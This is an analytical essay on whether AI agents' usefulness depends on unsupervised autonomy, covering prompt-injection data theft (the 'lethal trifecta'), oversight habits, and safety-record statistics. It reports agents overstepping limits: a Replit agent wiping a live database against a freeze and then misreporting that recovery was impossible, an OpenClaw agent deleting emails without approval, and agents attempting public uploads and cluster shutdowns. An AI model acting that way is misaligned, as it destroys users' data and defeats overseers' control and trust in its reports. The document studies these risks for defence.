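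Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which information to gather and how to use its computing power. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so in principle the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. Even so, the extra ability may not be worth the extra risk in every job.

### The 80 percent estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined a narrower class of systems, those that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the world. He thought the strongest reason to expect such systems was their usefulness. Many jobs, from running experiments to selling products, seem to call for such planning. He wrote that doing without it would reduce the risks but "would also substantially curtail the ways in which AI can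 be useful".

Carlsmith estimated an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems once doing so was possible and affordable. The other 20 percent was mainly for the possibility that planning and strategic understanding would not be very useful, or would be unnecessary for many tasks. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Several limited systems might also do the job together. In his example of automating a chief executive's planning, one system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. People could do some of these jobs, but Carlsmith expected pressure to automate those too as people became the slowest part of the process.

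The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought 80 percent was too low and compared planning agents with self-propelled vehicles. In the age of heavy steam engines, a sceptic could have raised doubts much like Carlsmith's, arguing that engines could not move themselves and that a conveyor belt would be better for many loads. But vehicles were worth having because they were general. One factory and a road network could serve almost every transport job, even where a purpose-built machine would have been better. Kokotajlo expects agents to be valuable for the same reason.

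A critic replied that Kokotajlo was relying on hindsight, since he had picked a technology now known to have succeeded. If Carlsmith gave his doubts a 20 percent chance of being right, such doubts should turn out wrong about four times in five, so one such case is no surprise. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was not positive evidence for agents. He meant only to show that someone could reasonably have been more than 90 percent sure about vehicles despite the doubts. The critic was not persuaded of that either, because it is hard to judge what people should have believed about cars when we know how they turned out.

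Companies now sell agents in large numbers, which mostly settles whether anyone has a reason to build them, but not whether agents have to work unsupervised to be useful. Carlsmith says that planning can be valuable in a system that only produces ideas for people to act on. Similarly, the success of the car shows that people wanted vehicles that could move themselves, but it is little evidence of how much they would have minded a limit on their speed.

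### What the argument requires

Let B be the benefit an agent brings and H the harm it can be expected to do, both in dollars a month. Suppose both rise with autonomy, as Shea-Blymyer suggests. That is not enough to show that safety and usefulness go together, because B and H may rise at different rates. If a restriction leaves a share b of the benefit and a share h of the harm, the strong form of the core-promise argument requires that for every possible restriction:

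b ≤ h, or very nearly

In other words, nobody can remove a given share of the harm without giving up at least about the same share of the benefit.

For example, suppose an email agent saves its user time worth $1,000 a month and causes $400 of expected harm. The user then makes it ask before writing to anyone new, which reduces the benefit to $900 and the harm to $100. Then b is 0.9 and h is 0.25, so the condition fails, and the net gain rises from $600 to $800. If the condition held, cutting the harm to $100 would leave no more than about $250 of benefit, and the user would be better off without the restriction.

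Cars do not meet this condition. If average speed on a road falls from 100 to 90 km/h, a journey takes 11 percent longer, but Nilsson's formula predicts about 34 percent fewer fatal crashes. Speed makes cars both useful and dangerous, yet drivers can give up a little of it and be much safer. Anyone who thinks agents are different needs a reason beyond the comparison with cars.

The strong form of the claim fails if even one restriction makes an agent safer with little loss of usefulness, and restricting OpenClaw's exposed connections does this. Durnas could instead argue that, even after a user has taken every such precaution, the remaining harm may be too great to tolerate and impossible to reduce further without losing the jobs that made the agent worth having. This weaker form is harder to answer, and whether it is true depends on the job.

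### An email agent with one ingredient removed

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a way to check this for one type of harm, the theft of private information. Willison, a programmer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", argues that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an outsider could have written
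- a way to send data out

An agent with all three can be tricked into passing its user's secrets to a stranger. Removing any one of them makes this kind of theft impossible. An email agent normally has all three, because the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent's job includes sending messages. The table shows which of the three some typical jobs require.

| Job | Private data | Outsiders' content | A way to send data out |
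|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find a contract that a supplier sent last year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft replies for the user to check and send | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send staff a report based on the user's own files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer public enquiries from a published price list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to clients without asking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
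| Book a hotel using the details in an invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the user removes the agent's access to private data, it can handle only the public enquiries. It can't look at old correspondence or check the calendar, so it is much less useful as a personal assistant. If the user instead keeps out content from outsiders, the agent can do only the staff report. It could still read messages from trusted colleagues, but colleagues forward things that strangers have written, so the user would have to exclude those as well.

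Removing the agent's ability to send data out reduces its usefulness least. It can still summarise, search and draft, and Willison also considers this the easiest of the three to restrict without making an agent far less useful. But the agent can no longer reply to clients or book the hotel, which are the jobs that let the user stop paying attention. So b may be close to 1 for someone who wanted help with a full inbox and close to 0 for someone who wanted never to open the inbox again, even though the restriction removes the same danger for both.

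The problem extends beyond email. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people have not yet appreciated how much it restricts the use of agents in business. Companies keep private customer records and invoices, receive documents from suppliers they don't control, and need to write back. An agent that settled billing disputes by itself would need all three ingredients.

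A company could instead keep all three ingredients and try to block the attacks. Willison is sceptical of products that promise to catch 95 percent of them, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter has a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the company removes an ingredient, repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances in this way.

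OpenAI began offering a restriction of this kind to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026. Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that could carry data out, although a hostile document can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Willison welcomed it, partly because it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI model that an attacker could fool. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and reduced functionality, which he thought worthwhile for people at unusual risk. He didn't quantify the loss, but the company evidently expects most people to prefer the less restricted version.

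None of this prevents accidents. The agent that deleted a Meta director's email did not need to send anything to do so, and an agent with only one of the three ingredients can still delete the wrong file.

### Supervising agents as people supervise people

*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, is the fullest reply to the core-promise argument. Lee points out that people have always handed work to others whose interests may differ from their own, and have developed ways to limit the damage. He expects most of these to work for AI agents, and some to work better than they do for people. Schneier similarly suggests in *AI & Humans* that the best leaders of mixed teams of people and AI may be those who excel at long-established principles of management.

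When Lee tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it asked him to approve commands he often didn't understand. He got annoyed and gave it blanket permission for many of them. He concedes that an agent is less valuable to someone who has to micromanage it, and that giving it more freedom could mean more harm. But he thinks approving each step is a poor way to supervise anyone.

He prefers security engineers' principle of least privilege, giving each worker access only to what the job requires. A new employee, for example, gets a key only to their own office. Companies can't apply this too strictly to people, who do many different jobs in a week and need things that nobody anticipated. It is easier with agents because a company can start a separate copy for each task, in a sealed-off workspace that contains only the relevant files. The agent can then work without interruption, and the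 user looks at the result. If the result is bad, the user deletes that copy and starts again.

This arrangement gives the agent a lot of autonomy inside the workspace and almost none outside it. The user loses little, because checking happens once, at the end. Software companies can already do this checking. They run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review each change, release it to perhaps one percent of users first, and keep the old version in case they need to go back.

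Giving an agent its own limited accounts extends the idea beyond programming. A user could give an email agent its own address, let it see the calendar but not change it, and share documents with it one at a time, as they might with a new assistant. For purchases, they could give it a card with a low spending limit. This addresses much of the worry about the bank account, because the agent can still buy a train ticket but can't lose more than the limit. Willison similarly recommends that coding agents' access keys belong to test accounts with strict spending caps. The main drawback is that the agent can't find a document that nobody thought to share.

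In their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that many forms of control fall between having a person approve everything and designing a model so well that nobody needs to watch it. They think people too often overlook these options, which include audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and least privilege.

The strength of Lee's reply depends partly on how capable the agents are. One reader objected that a sealed-off workspace is secure only if the agent can't break out, and that human approval helps only if the agent can't talk people into approving bad plans. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so he isn't trying to answer someone who expects it. But the objection already has some force for existing agents. Willison wrote in August 2026 that the best models had proved "astonishingly effective"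 at getting through firewalls when their instructions seemed to come from a credible source.

A more immediate problem is that Lee's best examples come from programming. He says that most workspaces will contain no real user data. This is plausible for code, but an agent that answers someone's email needs their real correspondence, and nobody can undo a message once the recipient has read it.

### When the software does the checking

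*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, criticises the usual promise that a person will catch an agent's mistakes. OpenAI, for instance, told people "you're always in control" because ChatGPT asks before doing anything consequential. Data & Society objects that this treats the user as the responsible party.

A study Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that such approval can achieve little. In it, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions may go ahead, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its plans.

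If these results hold in ordinary work, they undermine the assumption that harm always rises with autonomy. A developer who switches from approving commands to auto mode gives the agent more autonomy, gets fewer interruptions, and is exposed to fewer dangerous commands. But the comparison has limits, because Anthropic sells the product and software should be good at catching clearly dangerous commands. A polite reply to the wrong client would be much harder to spot. Willison finds it entirely believable that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it would still have let 11 percent of the commands through.

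Anthropic also hired an outside company to test whether hidden instructions could mislead its agents in auto mode. None of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and said he would keep looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

These results are about harm, but to find out whether Durnas is right, researchers would also have to measure how much useful work each restriction prevents. If they measured only harm, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. Durnas, Lee, and Mitchell and colleagues don't give a figure for lost work, and OpenAI gave none for Lockdown Mode. Researchers could give the same agent the same few hundred office tasks with and without a restriction, and count both the tasks it finished properly and the harm it did.

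### Which jobs can spare a check

Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses to argue against human supervision, also shows where supervision adds little delay. Lee imagines an agent that produces a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes. If the factory takes a year to build, a week of review delays it by about 2 percent and may prevent a very expensive mistake. Seeing the blueprint may also remind the managers of something they forgot to ask for. High-frequency trading is at the other extreme, because a program profits by acting before its competitors do and would be worthless if a trader had to approve each deal. Email is somewhere in between, since twenty seconds of checking is negligible for a letter that settles a lawsuit but too long for the fiftieth confirmation of a meeting.

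Lee is therefore right about jobs in which the agent can work on a copy, or in which something else takes much longer than the check. These include most programming, research on public web pages, and drafting plans and legal documents. Durnas is closer to the truth about jobs in which the agent needs private data, reads what strangers write, and has to act before anyone reviews what it is doing, such as replying to clients overnight. A user can still limit the damage, for example by letting the agent send only standard confirmations, but then the difficult replies have to wait until morning.

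In some jobs, an agent's autonomy may reduce its benefit as well as add to its harm. In *Two models for agentic AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu worries about agents that fight for their users in every conflict. He compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An AI trained to win would never swerve, and if both drivers had one, both would die. Acemoglu thinks AI could do a lot of good as an adviser that gives people reliable information when they need it. Such an adviser would give neighbours in a dispute most of the benefit of an agent and leave each of them free to back down.

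The hardest case is an assistant like OpenClaw, which became popular because it does everything. Its owner could replace it with several narrow agents: one that reads mail but can't send it, one that books travel using a card with a spending limit, and one that answers public enquiries. Each would be much safer than OpenClaw, but someone would have to pass information between them and decide what each may know, which is part of the work the owner had hoped to hand off.

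## How do people use AI agents in practice?

The ordinary-use argument depends on most people keeping their agents within sensible limits. The companies that run agents are in the best position to check this because their servers record how long an agent works and how often its user steps in. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such figures, mostly about agents that write software.

### How much freedom people give their agents

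Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, both in Claude Code and in products that customers built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

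The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but this doesn't show that people supervise agents closely, because the median counts every turn equally, however long it is. If someone asks an agent ten quick questions and then leaves it alone for 40 minutes, the median turn is still short, even though the agent did most of its work unwatched.

People also loosen the limits as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving anything in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experience may not explain the whole difference, because anyone who gets through 750 sessions in a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

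The figures from Anthropic's other customers are more reassuring. The company had Claude classify nearly a million actions. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. The true rates of human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

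People have taken up agents unevenly, according to OpenAI's data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1 percent of people with personal accounts who used either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex, compared with 17.3 percent of users in organisations. For most people, then, ordinary use of AI was still conversation. But the number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold in five months, and they were giving it larger tasks. The share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent.

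OpenAI's own staff used agents much more. On 11 June, the median employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile ran it for about 71 hours on an average day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, but they think its employees' use may show what others will do once agents are cheap and familiar.

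The work people use agents for is also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent operating software, such as releasing it or changing its configuration, rose from 14 to 21 percent. Writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20 percent. This shift matters for safety because a bad release can reach customers at once, whereas a bad repair may do no harm before someone tests it. A safety record from October would therefore cover a somewhat different mix of work from one made in April.

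Ordinary use can change even when users do nothing. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The maker therefore decides how much an agent may do unchecked for everyone who leaves the settings alone, whereas the ordinary-use argument assumes that users decide this.

### What an approval is worth

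People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 percent. The rate was 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. This rate isn't strictly comparable to the approval rate, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. They seem to care more about what the agent does than how it does it. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

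Many users let AI agents take some or all actions without asking permission. As of June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

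OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. Others gave Codex full access to avoid the interruptions, or approved commands they didn't understand. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have required a person's approval, and an automated reviewer rejected only 7. If the reviewer was right, a person would have answered about a hundred requests for each one worth refusing, which helps explain these habits.

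In an experiment by Anthropic, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and the results suggest that people pay less attention as they handle more approval requests. Testers refused the command about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests. Part of the drop may be due to testers who clicked quickly, since they would get through more requests. Testers may also have been less careful than they would be at home, because they worked in an environment built for the study and none of their own files were at stake.

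### Why checking becomes a habit

People monitor a machine less well once it has proved reliable, a problem psychologists call automation complacency. In a well-known 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers carry out several flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system watched the engines, and asked them to notice when the system missed a fault. Volunteers whose system was consistently reliable overlooked far more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When watching the system was their only task, they did it well. People who use agents are rarely in that position, because they hand over a job in order to get on with something else.

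The same thing happens on real roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Unlike most people who supervise an AI agent, she was paid to watch.

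Reliable automation also leaves people less able to step in. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the skill and follows the situation, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to agents. The paper adds that users have to supervise the agent as well as get their own work done, and that makers design mainly for getting the work done. Its argument relies on other people's research, much of it about older kinds of automation.

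In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each and controlled what the coding agent produced. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and in the other two passed the test but contained a fault that only closer reading or extra testing would reveal. Although participants knew that the test covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

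A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. When a hidden fault came straight after a task that had failed its test, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one faultless task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough for someone to relax. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions scored. They fixed 18 of 35 hidden faults, compared with 10 of 36 in the first half. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but people who learn what they missed may also look harder next time.

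### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic interprets its data more favourably. People who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. The company concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Driving instructors supervise in a similar way when they let the learner steer and keep a foot near the second brake pedal.

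The reasons people gave for interrupting, as Claude classified them, only partly fit this. In 32 percent of cases, they supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is paying attention, but not necessarily to danger. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more intervention however carefully anyone watches. It is also unclear from the published rates whether the interruptions happened in the sessions where users had stopped approving actions.

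Interviews suggest that many experienced users hardly watch their agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely followed an agent while it was running, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They put their effort into listing things the agent must not delete, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. One read every line of code going into serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

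That is a sensible way to divide one's attention, and it fits the high rejection rate for plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four ways. The ways that relied on planning led to fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible, so planning seems to help mainly by preventing them.

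Reviewing the result afterwards has weaknesses too. Some of the developers treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same assumption that let the hidden faults in *Looks Fine to Me* go unnoticed. Review also comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Practice with agents also does not seem to make people better at catching faults. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much participants had used agents and how many hidden faults they fixed. Programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If this holds in other fields, an experienced lawyer who is new to agents could supervise a legal agent well, while someone who has used agents for years without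 legal training could still miss an error in a contract.

Monitoring also gets harder as people run more agents at once, because a person can check what five agents produced but can't watch all of them work. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time. Inside the company, 28.6 percent of users had at least five running at some point.

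The agent also does some of the supervising. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Part of what looks like users' restraint comes from the agent's training, although Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Two deletions and two near misses

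In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit and posting about his progress on X. Replit's agent writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but on the ninth day of the project it wiped the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and recovered the data.

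Lemkin was using the product much as Replit markets it, and he had explicitly forbidden the action that caused the damage. But he had stated the freeze only in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. A working backup limited the harm, as did his refusal to rely on what the agent told him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

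In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account on X, she had spent weeks testing it on a small inbox, where it suggested what to delete and did nothing until she agreed. It worked well, so she connected it to her real inbox, which was far larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

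Yue called it a rookie mistake. Trusting an agent with a real inbox because of a small test was somewhat careless, but you would expect the same of anyone who had watched a tool succeed for weeks, even an expert on how AI goes wrong. The deletions, again, were forbidden, and she limited the damage only by running to the computer.

Some failures are caught before they do damage. In August 2026, Anthropic described undated cases from inside the company. In one, an agent tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In another, auto mode caught an agent that, during a long session, tried to shut down programs across a large computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

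Both cases were ordinary use by Anthropic's standards, since its staff work in auto mode by default. The company mentions no instruction against using the public site, and few people would think to give one. The report stayed private because a separate check blocked the agent's action before it ran. Lemkin and Yue had no such check and relied on instructions, which an agent could ignore or lose.

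### What the records leave out

The public knows about the two deletions because Lemkin and Yue chose to describe them to large audiences. Anthropic selected its near misses for an announcement that promoted auto mode. Someone who loses a folder to an agent and spends an hour recreating it will probably tell nobody, and if an agent nearly deletes the folder, its owner may never find out. Most users of agents have no habit of reporting such events. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots since 1976, so airlines and regulators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

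Company logs don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but each covers only one company's products. Nearly half of the actions that Anthropic classified outside Claude Code were also software engineering, where people can test the work before they use it. Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' separate requests into whole sessions or see whether a person reviews the work later. The permission records of someone who approves everything and then reads the result line by line can look much the same as those of someone who reads nothing.

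In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These percentages do not measure the chance of harm in an ordinary session, because flagged sessions are a small and unusual selection. The comparison between modes is also uncertain, because users chose their mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

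The logs can show that people approve nearly everything, that heavy users grant more freedom than newcomers, and that changing a default can change ordinary use within weeks. We can't yet tell from them how often that freedom leads to harm. To measure this, a company would have to publish the number of harmful actions per million under each permission setting, count the harmful actions it blocked separately, and follow up on what happened after the session closed.

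## How much does a good safety record prove?

Suppose a company publishes those figures. Its customers have used an agent for 10,000 tasks, with a person checking each one, and nobody has suffered a serious loss. Serious losses are still possible, but how common could they be without the company having seen one yet?

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one task ends in a serious loss. If p is the same for every task, and no task affects another, the chance of completing n tasks without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

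(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This means that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean record alone can't establish that.

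If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious loss, its true rate of serious losses could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 serious losses a day. To be confident of no more than one a day, the company would need three million tasks without a serious loss.

Those 10,000 tasks also tested the agent and its human checker together. If checkers catch nine out of ten serious mistakes, the agent alone could be making 3 in every 1,000 tasks. Without checkers, a million tasks a day could then lead to 3,000 losses a day. The company could estimate the agent's own error rate more precisely by counting the mistakes checkers caught as well as those they missed.

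### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. At the time, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

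Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because they would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that distance without a death. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths and have a 5 percent chance of none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's warning that proof could take hundreds of years. That warning applies to harder questions than whether the cars are at least as safe as people. Showing that they are a fifth safer would take more than ten billion miles of driving.

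The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The correction adds only about 9 percent to the distance, but it matters in principle because the rule of three assumes that failures happen independently, and two deaths in the same car are not independent.

### What Waymo's record supports

Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in five American metropolitan areas. Its figures imply 3 crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Crashes that caused any injury were 82 percent less common, and those that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less common. These gaps are much too large to be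 luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo counts only miles driven with no human at the wheel in its safety record. Driving without a human is what makes a robotaxi different from a taxi, so the core-promise argument has little force against this record. A comparable record for AI agents would include only tasks in which no person approved the steps.

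The record is weaker for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in three of them, because its cars had none there. The rule of three shows how much each of those zeros is worth:

| Area | Miles without a serious crash | Highest rate the record allows, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
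| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than human drivers by this measure. The Austin record only just supports the same conclusion. The Atlanta record doesn't, because human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, and would have had none about 15 percent of the time. Given their success in other cities, Waymo's cars are probably safer in Atlanta too, but this assumes that Atlanta's roads are similar. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception in its headline, although injury crashes there were 84 percent below the human rate, according to Waymo's own figures.

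Waymo's record also cannot show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The company groups deaths with serious injuries, and at the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of RAND's threshold, and it does include a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the company's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human figures do.

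The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so the comparison covers neither. The human figures do include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them does not prove that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo itself says the comparison can't establish whether its cars are "safe enough". To judge that, the company relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it prepares before releasing a new version of the system.

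### When the next task is unlike the last

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is how far the cars have gone without an accident. He also says the calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. For a car, use includes the roads and the pattern of driving.

When people give an agent more autonomy, they stop checking drafts, set longer tasks and connect more accounts, so the p in the formula no longer stands for the same thing. Ten thousand tasks completed without a loss under a checker put an upper limit on the chance of a loss on the next checked task, but not on the chance of a loss without a checker. More supervised tasks would only make the estimate for supervised work more precise.

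The classic illustration of how a good record can mislead is Bertrand Russell's chicken, which Nassim Taleb later made a turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey every day for 1,000 days, and each meal gives it more reason to trust him. By the rule of three, the turkey could put the daily risk of harm at no more than 0.3 percent. The farmer kills it just before Thanksgiving, when its confidence is highest.

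A post on the blog yakko.dev applies the turkey problem to OpenClaw, an agent with access to its owner's whole computer. The post argues that an owner who has had no trouble with the agent gives it more tasks and more access, so the first serious failure comes when it can do the most damage.

Suppose an owner lets an agent put $100 at risk in the first month and doubles the amount after every month without trouble. In the tenth month, the agent can lose $51,200, slightly more than in the previous nine months combined. Even if the agent is no more likely to fail than at the start, the expected loss is 512 times as large. Summer Yue similarly connected her agent to her real inbox because it had worked well on a small one, and it then deleted her emails.

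The comparison with the turkey is unfair in one respect. The farmer fed the turkey in order to kill it, so the feeding and the killing had the same cause. An agent's mistakes may be rare accidents, in which case a long clean record is a good reason to expect few of them. The comparison fits better if an agent behaves well only because someone is checking.

### Trust in small steps

People could reply that a growing safety record can justify growing trust, as it does elsewhere. A trainee surgeon assists at first, then does routine operations with a senior surgeon in the room, and years later does difficult ones alone. Software companies release a new version to a few users before they release it to everyone.

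The reply is sound, but it works only if trust grows no faster than the evidence. If an agent can lose at most L dollars on a task and has completed n similar tasks without a loss, the expected loss per task is no more than about 3L/n. To keep this to about $1, a user needs 300 such tasks for a limit of $100, and 150,000 for a limit of $50,000. Someone who raises the limit from $100 to $50,000 after 300 tasks accepts an expected loss of up to $500 per task. That is the worst case consistent with the record, and a user with other evidence about the agent could reasonably raise the limit faster.

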